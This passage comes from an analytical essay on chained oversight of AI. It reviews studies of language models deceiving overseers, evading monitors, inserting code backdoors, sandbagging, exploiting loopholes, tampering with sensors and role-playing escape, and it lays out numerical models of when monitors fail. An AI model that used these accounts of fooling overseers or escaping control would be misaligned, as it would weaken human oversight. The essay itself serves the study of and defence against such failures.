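A simpler explanation, without deceit, is that the weak model's labels carry little information where it is unsure, so they do little to counteract the conflicting goal. This would also explain why training the strong model only on confident, correct labels didn't help, since those labels provide no supervision in the blind spots. The overseer misses the mistakes under either explanation, but only a deceitful model would search for new blind spots.

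One result supports supervising in small steps. When the weak model supervised an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one, the deception score was consistently lower than with direct supervision, though the improvement was limited.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, April 2026) measures something closer to confident error. Each model assigns a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the answer that people preferred, and a score below 0.5 counts as a mistake. The paper defines blind-spot deception as the share of the strong model's mistakes in which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. At the main threshold, this means that the strong model's score is below 0.25 and the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The definition does not require the strong model to know the right answer, so it can count an honest mistake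 as deception.

They compared four ways of training the two models on two datasets of human preferences:

| Training of weak model, then strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then supervised | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, then supervised | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning for both | 45.7% | 7.3% |

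The worst combination on one dataset was not the worst on the other. Osooli and colleagues infer that the weak model's training affects where its blind spots are. A developer who knew only how capable the two models were could not have predicted a range from 0.2% to 46%.

Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues tested, the variance of the strong model's confidence was the best warning sign of blind-spot deception, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation is built into the definition, because few confidence scores could fall as low as 0.25 in the calmest settings, where their standard deviation was about 0.12. In the most extreme setting, the standard deviation was about 0.30. Osooli and colleagues call the correlations exploratory because they tested only eight settings and only Llama-family models.

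### Better models make more convincing mistakes

A wrong answer can also get past an overseer simply because a stronger model wrote it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nobody had asked either model to mislead the judge. The weak model's solutions often contradicted themselves, whereas the strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

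A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which may or may not make up for this. Suppose the weak model is wrong half the time and the strong one a fifth of the time. At the rejection rates above, 16% of the weak model's answers would be wrong and approved (0.5 × 0.32), compared with 17% of the strong model's (0.2 × 0.83). The overseer would approve about as many errors from the strong model as from the weak one, despite the strong model's much greater accuracy.

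On problems of medium difficulty, judges also became steadily more accurate as their own ability to solve the problems increased. On hard mathematics, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a judge than a model with 7 billion parameters. An overseer slightly better than the last one may therefore improve least at checking hard problems and the output of strong models, where checking is most needed.

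*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from difficult mathematics. Three models each checked their own solutions step by step, and on nearly all problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The paper suggests that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But if 80% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves every step already judges 80% of them correctly. The models' higher scores show that they caught some of their own errors, but not how many they missed.

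### Measuring deceivers and detectors

Early research on deception tested only the deceiver. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) gave ten models short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model, playing someone who wants to protect the object, must point to a room. Across all the tasks, GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive option 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, and a later GPT-3 model chose it 62.7% of the time. On the two simpler kinds of task, GPT-4 chose it 98.3% and 100% of the time.

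This is a large jump between generations, but the stories supplied much of what the models needed to deceive. As *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, the prompts spelled out who knew what and gave the model a goal that deception would achieve. The results therefore show that the models can deceive, not that they have a deceptive aim of their own. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear whether the jump came from size, memorised text or newer training methods. Hagendorff also found that the newer models were much better at predicting what a misled person would believe. Both an overseer and a deceiver could use that skill, so the experiment doesn't show which gained more.

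A fairer comparison measures deception and detection in the same game. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 rounds of a game in which two impostors secretly kill crewmates, while the five crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. The models received the rules but no advice on how to deceive. Each model earned an Elo rating for deception from its games as an impostor and another for detection from its games as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were much better than the others at deceiving, but smaller and non-reasoning models detected impostors about as well as the leading models did.

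This is close to the evidence needed to support the objection, though the game may exaggerate the difference. One crewmate among five affects the result less than one impostor among two, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone. Detection ratings would therefore tend to bunch together even if some models were far better detectors. A separate set of 400 games partly avoids this problem because one model played every member of a side. Llama 3.3 did better as the impostors, and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as the crewmates. This result also supports the objection, but it comes from only one pair of models.

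In another experiment, reported in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), Coffey, Odoi and colleagues told AI sellers to hide a used car's failing transmission while negotiating its sale. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read each seller's private reasoning and messages. It raised 179 alerts per 100 negotiations when the seller was the same model as the monitor, but 83 to 108 when the seller was one of two much larger models. Coffey and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have hidden their deception better.

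False alarms account for much of that difference. In a sample of 60 alerts, 65% of those about the small seller were correct, compared with 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. At these rates, the small seller had about 116 correct alerts and the larger ones had 75 to 97. The remaining difference could mean that the monitor missed more of the larger sellers' deception or that those sellers deceived less, but Coffey and colleagues did not measure missed deception. They did find that detection alone was not enough, since the smallest buyer accepted most of the deals a large seller offered, even with the monitor warning it.

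Lies can also become easier to detect as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One detector was an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, and the other three used the model's internal states or the probabilities it gave to certain answers. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is evidence against the objection, at least for an overseer with access to the successor's internals.

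The result did not hold for lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues made 13 models with hidden habits, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English, and trained them to deny these habits. The median accuracy of the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is guessing. The AI judge still reached 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the model's belief. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, was also probably stronger than any model it judged, so its success is little evidence that weaker overseers would do as well. Nobody has yet shown whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models grow.

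A model's skill at deceiving does harm only if the model uses it. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured how often models deceive in a game where one player knows which room is deadly. In November 2026, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. It also varied widely within companies, from 59% to 100% among the Claude models and from 6% to 90% among the GPT models. A developer therefore can't assume that a successor will be as honest as its overseer just because the same company made both.

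The evidence on the objection's central question, whether an overseer can detect its successor's deception, is suggestive at best. The *Among Us* ratings support the objection, but they come from one game and from models that were current in April 2025. Coffey and colleagues cite research on four other oversight games, some of which favour the overseer and some the model it oversees. A direct test of the chain would have each model try to catch its own successor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso rated deception and detection for several successive Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their games mixed models from many developers at random.

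### When the overseer doesn't know what to check

The objection assumes that an overseer fails because it is weaker than its successor. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that AI monitors can fail at a task that requires almost no ability. The monitors read exchanges in which an assistant gives a customer a detail from that customer's own records, such as a delivery address, and had to decide whether the assistant had given out another customer's data by mistake.

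Xu first worked out how well any monitor could do. Let TV (total variation distance) measure how different exchanges with a leak look from exchanges without one, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look the same. The best possible accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of exchange, is

½ + ½ TV.

At TV = 0, no monitor can do better than 50%, however capable it is. The oversight gap is the difference between this limit and what a monitor achieves.

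At TV = 1 the leaks were obvious. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that their delivery address is "O+", a blood type. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, but nine models averaged 60.9%. Their oversight gaps ranged from 30 to 49 points. Xu found no clear relation between the gap and a model's capability (rank correlation 0.15), although with nine models only a strong relation would have shown up.

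An extra sentence in the instructions asking whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. In another test, where a single exchange could not reveal the leak, six models averaged 68.2% when given only the customer's true record and 100% when Xu also told them to compare it with the assistant's answer. The comparison rule did not help without the record, and models that had to imagine the correct value scored 50.4%.

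If poor procedure is often what makes oversight fail, the small-gap premise matters less than both sides assume. A much weaker overseer could do well with the right evidence and a clear rule, and even an overseer as capable as its successor could fail without them. Developers would also have an easier fix than taking smaller steps between models. For example, they could run the successor twice with one detail changed and tell the overseer exactly what to compare.

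But the leaks these monitors looked for were accidental and did not change when the instructions improved, whereas a deceptive successor could adapt. Xu's results also show that an instruction can work well for one kind of leak and miss others. Monitors that compared only the requested item across two runs caught 99.7% of the leaks in that item but 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the answer. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the harmless answers.

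The best procedure also varied by problem. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with the user's existing views, and had the monitors compare its answers to users with opposite opinions. The monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the comparison rule (89%) than without it (99%). A developer would have to test each overseer on each kind of failure.

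A narrower version of the objection still holds. Someone has to know what the overseer should compare, and a successor that is better at misleading may deceive it about something nobody thought to include. Following a checklist well would not help the overseer catch this, because it would need to anticipate a deception that no earlier model had tried. None of these experiments measures that ability.

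## A numerical model of chained oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. The researchers made language models compete in games where one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured how each side's skill rises with a model's general ability, then used the results to calculate the odds for a whole chain.

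The researchers built the model because arguments for chained oversight had mostly been qualitative, whereas other dangerous technologies have numerical risk limits. US rules, for example, require the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

### Two ratings for every model

Engels and colleagues rate the players in each game with the Elo system. An overseer with a rating of *G* beats a successor with a rating of *H* with probability

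*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer 100 rating points behind wins 36% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that a rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so adding the same number of points to everyone's rating leaves all the odds unchanged.

Each language model gets two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the AI being overseen. Engels and colleagues call these roles the Guard and the Houdini. They let the models play each other in both roles and found the ratings that best fitted the results. For general ability they used a third rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The general gap is the difference between two models' Arena ratings, and the relevant gap is *H* − *G*, the overseen model's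 Houdini rating minus the overseer's Guard rating.

### How general ability becomes skill at one game

Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to go through three phases as general ability grows. Below some level *g*₁, a player is hopeless and getting slightly smarter doesn't help, as with a toddler at chess. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above *g*₂ there is nothing left to learn, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. On the sloping part, a player with general rating *g* has a game rating of

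*s*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁),

where *s*₁ is the rating on the lower plateau. The slope α is the number of points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability.

A slope above 1 turns a small gap in general capability into a larger gap in a specific role. Suppose a successor is 50 general points ahead of its overseer, and the overseer would win half its games against a copy of itself. If the slope for the successor's role is 1, the successor plays that role 50 points better than the copy would and wins 57% of the time. If the slope is 3, it plays 150 points better and wins 70% of the time.

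The researchers tested the shape of the curve with a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected curve, with an upper plateau where models had found the winning strategy. Some models, especially weaker ones, deviated from the curve.

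### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers act as the overseer and one secret Mafia member acts as the successor. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss who the Mafia player might be and vote someone out. Both sides played better as general ability increased, but the villagers' detection improved faster than the Mafia player's deception.

In Debate, the overseer judges which of two AIs is arguing for the right answer. More capable judges were more accurate, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters compete with each other. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions, but on a third, BoolQ, more capable judges were barely more accurate.

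Backdoor Code comes closest to the sabotage that worries critics of chained oversight. The attacker changes a working Python program so that it still passes hidden tests but gives a wrong answer on one input of its choice, and the overseer then reviews the code. In one successful case, GPT-4o altered a program about collecting rubbish so that it went wrong only on the second-to-last day, and only for certain amounts of rubbish. Only three of the reviewing models noticed.

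The attackers' slope in this game was steeper than the reviewers' because smarter attackers were better programmers. They won more often because more of their backdoors passed the tests and went wrong on the chosen input. Once the code worked, their backdoors were no harder to detect, so the steeper slope gives no sign that smarter attackers were better at fooling a reviewer.

In Wargames, a role-playing exercise, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the monitor trying to contain it. A third, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events over five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped. More capable models did better as the monitor but hardly any better as the escaping AI, possibly because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator's tendencies also shaped the stories. In about 12% of them, it introduced the same scientist, Dr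 Anya Sharma, usually as the person the AI tries to manipulate.

### Success across a 400-point gap

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that a chain would reach an AI 400 general points above the first overseer. For each game they chose the number of links that gave the best chance:

| Game | Overseer's line | Successor's line | Best chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
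| Mafia | Rises, steeper | Rises, shallower | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises, shallower | Rises, steeper | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge that guessed at random would pick the right side half the time. A single link with no real oversight would therefore do almost as well as the best chain.

The slopes favoured the overseer in Mafia and Wargames too, but the chances of successful oversight there are poor because they also depend on how high each line starts. In Wargames, the AI often escaped whatever its general ability, so the monitors had a large disadvantage to overcome. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, reviewers started well ahead, and even the strongest attackers could not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. The 10.0% forecast for Backdoor Code depends on the attackers'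 steeper line continuing beyond the models tested.

All four figures rely on an extension of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' online summary of the work, lists models with Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no model in the experiment played an opponent rated 400 points higher. The summary also reports that the chance of success in these games falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

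### Dividing the gap into steps

The simplest version of the calculation sets both slopes to 1, so that 100 points of general ability add 100 points to both deceiving and detecting. Let *b* be the overseer's advantage at equal general skill, meaning the number of points by which its rating would exceed that of an equally capable AI on the other side. If a developer divides a general gap of *D* points into *n* equal steps, the successor's lead at every link is *D*/*n* − *b*, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

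*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *b*)/400))^(−*n*).

Here are the results for a general gap of 400 points:

| Overseer's advantage | Chance of beating an equally capable AI | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 200 points | 76% | 24% | 25% | 21% | 17% | 6% |
| 400 points | 91% | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% | 37% |
| 800 points | 99% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 90% |

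When the two sides would be evenly matched at equal general skill, dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. It succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 1.7% with four. Each of the four steps is easier than the single large one, but the overseer is still the weaker player at every step and has to win all four.

With no advantage, adding steps lowers the chance of success for any gap *D*, not just 400 points. The chance is 1 divided by (1 + 10^(*D*/(400*n*)))^*n*. Multiplying out that power gives 1 + 10^(*D*/400), the value for a single step, plus extra positive terms whenever *n* is more than 1. Adding steps also lowers the chance if the successor has the advantage.

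When overseers have a 400-point advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only up to a point. The chain succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Smaller steps make each link safer, but an overseer with this advantage still loses to an equally capable AI one time in 11, and every extra link adds another chance to lose. A chain of eight links would succeed less than half the time even if each successor were no more capable than its overseer, so it would probably fail even if the small-gap premise were true.

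Engels and colleagues also derived the best number of steps for a game that strongly favours the overseer. The chance of failure at one link is then roughly proportional to 10^(*D*/(400*n*)), and the chance of failure somewhere in the chain is roughly *n* times that. The total is smallest when

*n* = *D* ln 10 / 400,

or one step for about every 174 general points. A gap of 1,500 points calls for eight or nine steps.

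Chains of this kind can work very well. Suppose the gap is 1,500 points and the overseer has a 1,000-point advantage at equal skill. Oversight in one step succeeds about 5% of the time, because the successor is far ahead overall. A chain of eight steps succeeds about 93% of the time. This is the best numerical support for chained oversight, but it requires an overseer at every link that would beat an equally capable AI more than 99% of the time.

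### When one side improves faster

When the slopes differ, equal steps in general capability produce links of unequal difficulty. Suppose the overseer starts with a 400-point advantage, detection rises by 1 point and deception by 2 for each point of general capability, and each successor is 100 general points above its overseer. The overseer's chance of success is 76% at the first link, 64% at the second, 50% at the third and 36% at the fourth. The developer couldn't see this decline on the general scale, where every step is 100 points.

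Backdoor Code has slopes of this kind, and Engels and colleagues found a "Goldilocks zone" in it, a middle range of gaps where two steps work best. At larger gaps, the reviewers no longer have their initial advantage, and a single step is the best of several bad options. In the other three games, the best number of steps keeps rising with the gap.

This suggests that a chain might be worth building where the oversight task favours the overseer at equal skill and detection improves at least as fast as deception. Engels and colleagues recommend both properties, with a steep line for the overseer and a shallow one for the successor.

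### One uneven step

Every AI in these calculations falls exactly on its line. Engels and colleagues do not calculate what happens if one departs from it, but their formula is easy to extend to that case.

In the two-step chain with a 400-point advantage, the overseer has a 76% chance of success at each link, which gives 58% overall. If the second successor is 400 points better at deceiving than its general rating predicts, the chance at the second link falls from 76% to 24%, and the chance for the whole chain falls from 58% to about 18%. On the general scale, the chain still has two steps of 200 points.

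Most of the drop in the chain's success rate comes from the extra skill itself. If the two overseers had each faced 200 unexpected points, the chain would have succeeded 25% of the time. The rest of the drop comes from concentrating all 400 points at one link.

Smaller steps in general ability hardly help if the whole jump happens at one link. When it happens at the last link, the best chain has four steps and succeeds about 22% of the time. The overseer at that link has at most an even chance of success, however close the two AIs are in general ability, because the jump cancels the overseer's entire advantage.

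Uneven gains can also favour the overseer. If the AI that passes the first check turns out to be 400 points better at detecting than its line predicts, the chain's chance rises from 58% to 74%. But that is a gain of 16 points, against a loss of 40 from the equivalent jump in deceiving, because a link that already succeeds 76% of the time has more room to get worse than better. If each link has an equal chance of a 400-point surprise in either direction, the two-step chain succeeds only 37% of the time. (For an overseer that would probably lose anyway, surprises help on average.)

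The likelihood of a 400-point surprise, which corresponds to a tenfold change in odds, is unknown. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose more than fiftyfold on one test and hardly at all on another, so gains in different abilities can differ by this much. But those were fixed tests without an opponent, and deception ratings might vary less. A jump that improved both deception and detection would also do less harm, because the AI that made the jump would later be a better overseer.

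### How far the lines can be trusted

Engels and colleagues chose straight lines as a simplification and acknowledge that real gains may not be linear. Their chain calculations for the four games also leave out the upper plateau, where more ability no longer helps. This omission probably makes the forecast for Backdoor Code too pessimistic. Attackers in that game improved by writing more backdoors that worked, so the line should flatten once nearly all of them work.

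On the other hand, the backdoors were easier to spot than real ones would be. Most were simple conditions in single-file programs, triggered by particular inputs and often obvious to a human reader. A real attacker could spread a flaw over several files, and nobody knows what the two lines would look like then.

Chatbot Arena ratings are a doubtful measure of intelligence because they reflect what people like in an answer. Random error in the general rating also tends to make fitted slopes shallower than the true ones. The models were also old. The highest-rated was a version of ChatGPT-4o, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that had an advantage at deception in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* games.

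Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a mathematical reason to distrust trends from small models. Canale studied the effort needed to correct various kinds of bad behaviour to a fixed standard, where the effort for each kind grows at its own rate as models get larger. Suppose that one problem takes 100 hours to correct and another takes 1 hour, and that each tenfold increase in model size doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 30. The total rises from 101 hours to 230 after one increase and to 1,300 after two. Extrapolating from the first two sizes would have given about 520. Canale proves that in sums of this kind the fastest-growing part eventually determines how fast the total grows, and that fits to small models underestimate the later growth. A successor can choose among several ways to deceive, so its line might bend upwards for the same reason, once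 a fast-improving method overtakes the others.

Canale's measurements suggest that such differences in rate are real. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the training needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For risky dispositions, such as those a model expresses when asked about itself, the training needed grew about threefold for each tenfold increase in size. The estimate for sycophancy was nearly eightfold, but it was too uncertain for Canale to classify. A single trend for "safety" would therefore describe none of the three well, although these figures measure how much training correction takes, not the chance of catching a deceptive model.

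*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared overseers and the models they oversee across several sizes. Qwen2.5 monitors read the written reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors caught more of the cheating, but one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch because their reasoning read better. The chain calculations for the four games do not allow for the overseer's gains levelling off, as they seemed to here.

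On some tasks, such as the data-leak checks that Xu studied, the overseer's line may not rise at all.

### Links, liars and repairs

Engels and colleagues simulated only single links and then multiplied their success probabilities. This is correct if the links are independent, but they warn that errors at one link might make errors at the next more or less likely. Such a correlation could make the chain more likely to succeed. If two links each succeed 76% of the time and always succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 58% if they are independent. However, the two overseers could not catch each other's mistakes, because they would fail in the same cases.

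The games also assume that every successor is trying to win against its overseer. In practice, a developer would face a mix of honest and deceptive successors. If each successor independently had a one-in-ten chance of being deceptive, the two-step chain that succeeds 58% of the time when every successor is deceptive would avoid an undetected deceiver about 95% of the time. Success rates from the games are therefore not estimates of how often a real chain would end in disaster.

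Counting a win as success has the opposite problem. An overseer that catches a deceptive successor has prevented one deception, but the next link needs an overseer that people can trust. The developer would first have to retrain or replace the AI that was caught, and retraining might only teach it to hide better. The formula assumes that people can rely on a successor once it has been caught, so it omits this step, which may be the hardest part of the job.

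The researchers told the models to deceive because they could not train adversarial versions of the study's many commercial models. They think this method may understate what a truly adversarial AI could do. They hope more realistic versions of the games will eventually yield an estimate of the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They leave open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world.

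### Changing the lines

A line describes how well models of different ability do under one procedure, which a developer can change. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) did this by continuing to train the monitor while the AI it watched was learning. The tasks included answering questions with a search engine and shopping on a simulated website. With one comparison method, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. When the monitor kept adapting, deception was low in the end, and a weaker monitor eventually did about as well as one matched to the AI. In Elo terms, the weaker monitor gained detection skill without first gaining general ability.

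This is encouraging for chained oversight, but it applies only to deception that a developer can recognise and train against. If a successor began deceiving in a new way after training, its monitor would no longer be adapting unless the developer kept updating it.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) studies another procedure, in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers while people or AIs label training data. The main result, according to Canale, is that undetected deception in Llama 3 models fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But the comparison held the detector's success rate at 99% for every model size, while the worry about the chain is that detectors will get worse as successors improve. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught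 at least 80% of lies, and it was sensitive to the kind of data.

*FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges and agents of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, in all 16 combinations. Each judge had to tell deceptive records of an agent's work from honest ones. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Letting the judges reason at length did not consistently help, because the larger agents' fabrications were coherent. A system that combined a language model with formal verification, in which a program checks mathematically whether stated conditions hold, stayed above 90% accuracy at every agent size. Its accuracy changed less with agent size than that of any overseer in the other follow-up studies.

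With formal checks, a judge of 7 billion parameters could oversee an agent ten times its size with little loss of accuracy, so the gap in general capability hardly mattered. But someone first has to state the conditions to be checked, which requires knowing what correct work in the field looks like.

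## Work in fields the overseer does not understand

Formal checks let a small judge oversee a much larger model, but only where someone can specify in advance what correct work looks like. An overseer may be unable to specify that if its successor uses concepts or methods the overseer lacks. This gap matters even when the successor is honest.

An overseer that meets unfamiliar work can be in one of three positions:

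- It could not have produced the work but can check it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, for example, but multiplying two proposed factors is easy.
- It can check the work only with help, such as an explanation, an experiment or a computer program.
- It can't tell good work from bad even when the work is in front of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suspects that AI assistance would struggle to turn average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, into judges of new research in string theory.

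A chain of overseers only requires that each overseer can check its successor's work, alone or with help. The objection therefore depends on cases where a successor is slightly ahead overall but does work that its overseer can't check even with help.

### Knowing less than the system under review

Paul Christiano described one way this can happen, which he called the informed oversight problem. An agent A proposes an action *y*, an overseer B gives it the score B(*y*), and A learns to propose actions that score well. U(*y*) is how good the action really is. According to a LessWrong reference page, *informed oversight*, B's score should be as good an estimate of U(*y*) as anyone could make with all the information that A has.

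An overseer can be more intelligent than the agent and still be unable to judge its actions, because it lacks knowledge the agent has. Suppose an AI defends a computer network and has learned from a long record of attacks that a certain pattern of traffic comes before a break-in. Its overseer sees the same traffic but doesn't know the pattern. When the AI proposes switching off a server, the overseer can't tell whether this would stop an attack or cause a pointless outage. If the overseer approves only actions whose benefits it can foresee, the AI has no reason to use what it has learned. If the overseer also approves actions it doesn't understand, some of them will be harmful.

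The overseer needs the facts that the AI relied on, not a full understanding of how the AI works, and those facts can be much easier to get. A program that fits a straight line to thousands of measurements finds the slope far faster than a person could, but a person can then read the slope. Nobody has an equally simple way to read what a large neural network has learned. One proposed remedy is to let B inspect A's reasoning, but this works only if B knows enough about A's design to interpret that reasoning.

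Waiting to see how an action turns out doesn't always help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted futures look good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, which then show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The model has information that the cameras are wrong, but that information isn't in the pictures.

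### Solutions an overseer would not recognise

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a more extreme case. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts others don't know to form plans they would not expect to work, even if they saw the plans in advance. Someone in the 11th century could understand a plan to cool a house by running river water through it, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

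How much this matters depends on the subject. The reference page *strong uncontainability* points out that no agent, however clever, can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses. People know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no ordinary reaction will turn lead into gold. They understand human psychology far less well, and the tricks they have found for exploiting it were often surprising. An overseer might therefore be right to trust its judgement of a successor's chemistry but not of a message the successor wrote to persuade somebody.

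The air conditioner example spans about 900 years. A defender of the chain could reply that each overseer would be only a few years behind, and that an engineer in 1900 would have understood an air conditioner from 1902. This is a good reply for fields that develop gradually, but some fields develop quickly. The first nuclear reactor, a large stack of graphite and uranium, ran in Chicago in 1942. A physicist who saw the plans in 1937 would have had little reason to expect it to work, because chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium atoms can split until the end of 1938. Other laboratories confirmed the discovery within weeks of hearing about it. A gap of a few years had put the reactor beyond the best physicists' judgement, but an explanation and an experiment were enough to bring their understanding up to date.

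An overseer can also test an invention without understanding it. For example, anyone can feel whether a new device has made a house cooler. Side effects are harder to notice. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for about 40 years before two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Trials are a good substitute for understanding when failures appear quickly and are easy to reverse.

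### Mathematics that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is the field where a weak overseer has the best chance of supervising a much stronger successor. In December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by one of its internal Claude models. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples and never stretching a length by more than a fixed factor. It asks whether every such operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself, so the answer is no.

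The argument is only five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). It has also been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three independent checkers accepted the 3,753-line Lean version. Two preprints from 2023 had argued for the opposite answer, one of them by Per Enflo, who had solved the problem for a broader class of spaces. The machine check shows that both are wrong without anyone having to decide whose judgement to trust.

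None of these checkers could have found the counterexample. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows those rules. Fluent writing helps a strong model's mistakes get past AI judges but has no effect on a proof checker, so a more capable author gains almost no advantage over it.

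The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested this on a much larger scale. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic wrote with Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that every independent checker accepted the proof, although nobody could yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered".

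Requiring formal proofs used to be impractical because writing them took too much labour. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. An overseer can now demand a formal proof and leave most of the writing to the successor.

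### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this version could pass, so a statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. For example, if the Lean code covered only fourth powers, a checker would accept an argument that Fermat already knew.

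The same thing can happen with a single missing word. For any operator *T* and any nonzero point *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form a subspace that *T* maps into itself. This subspace is too small to fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, but it may not be closed, meaning that it may lack some of its limit points. The counterexample therefore depends on the word "closed". When Go Check Yourself deleted that condition from the Lean statement, the proof no longer passed.

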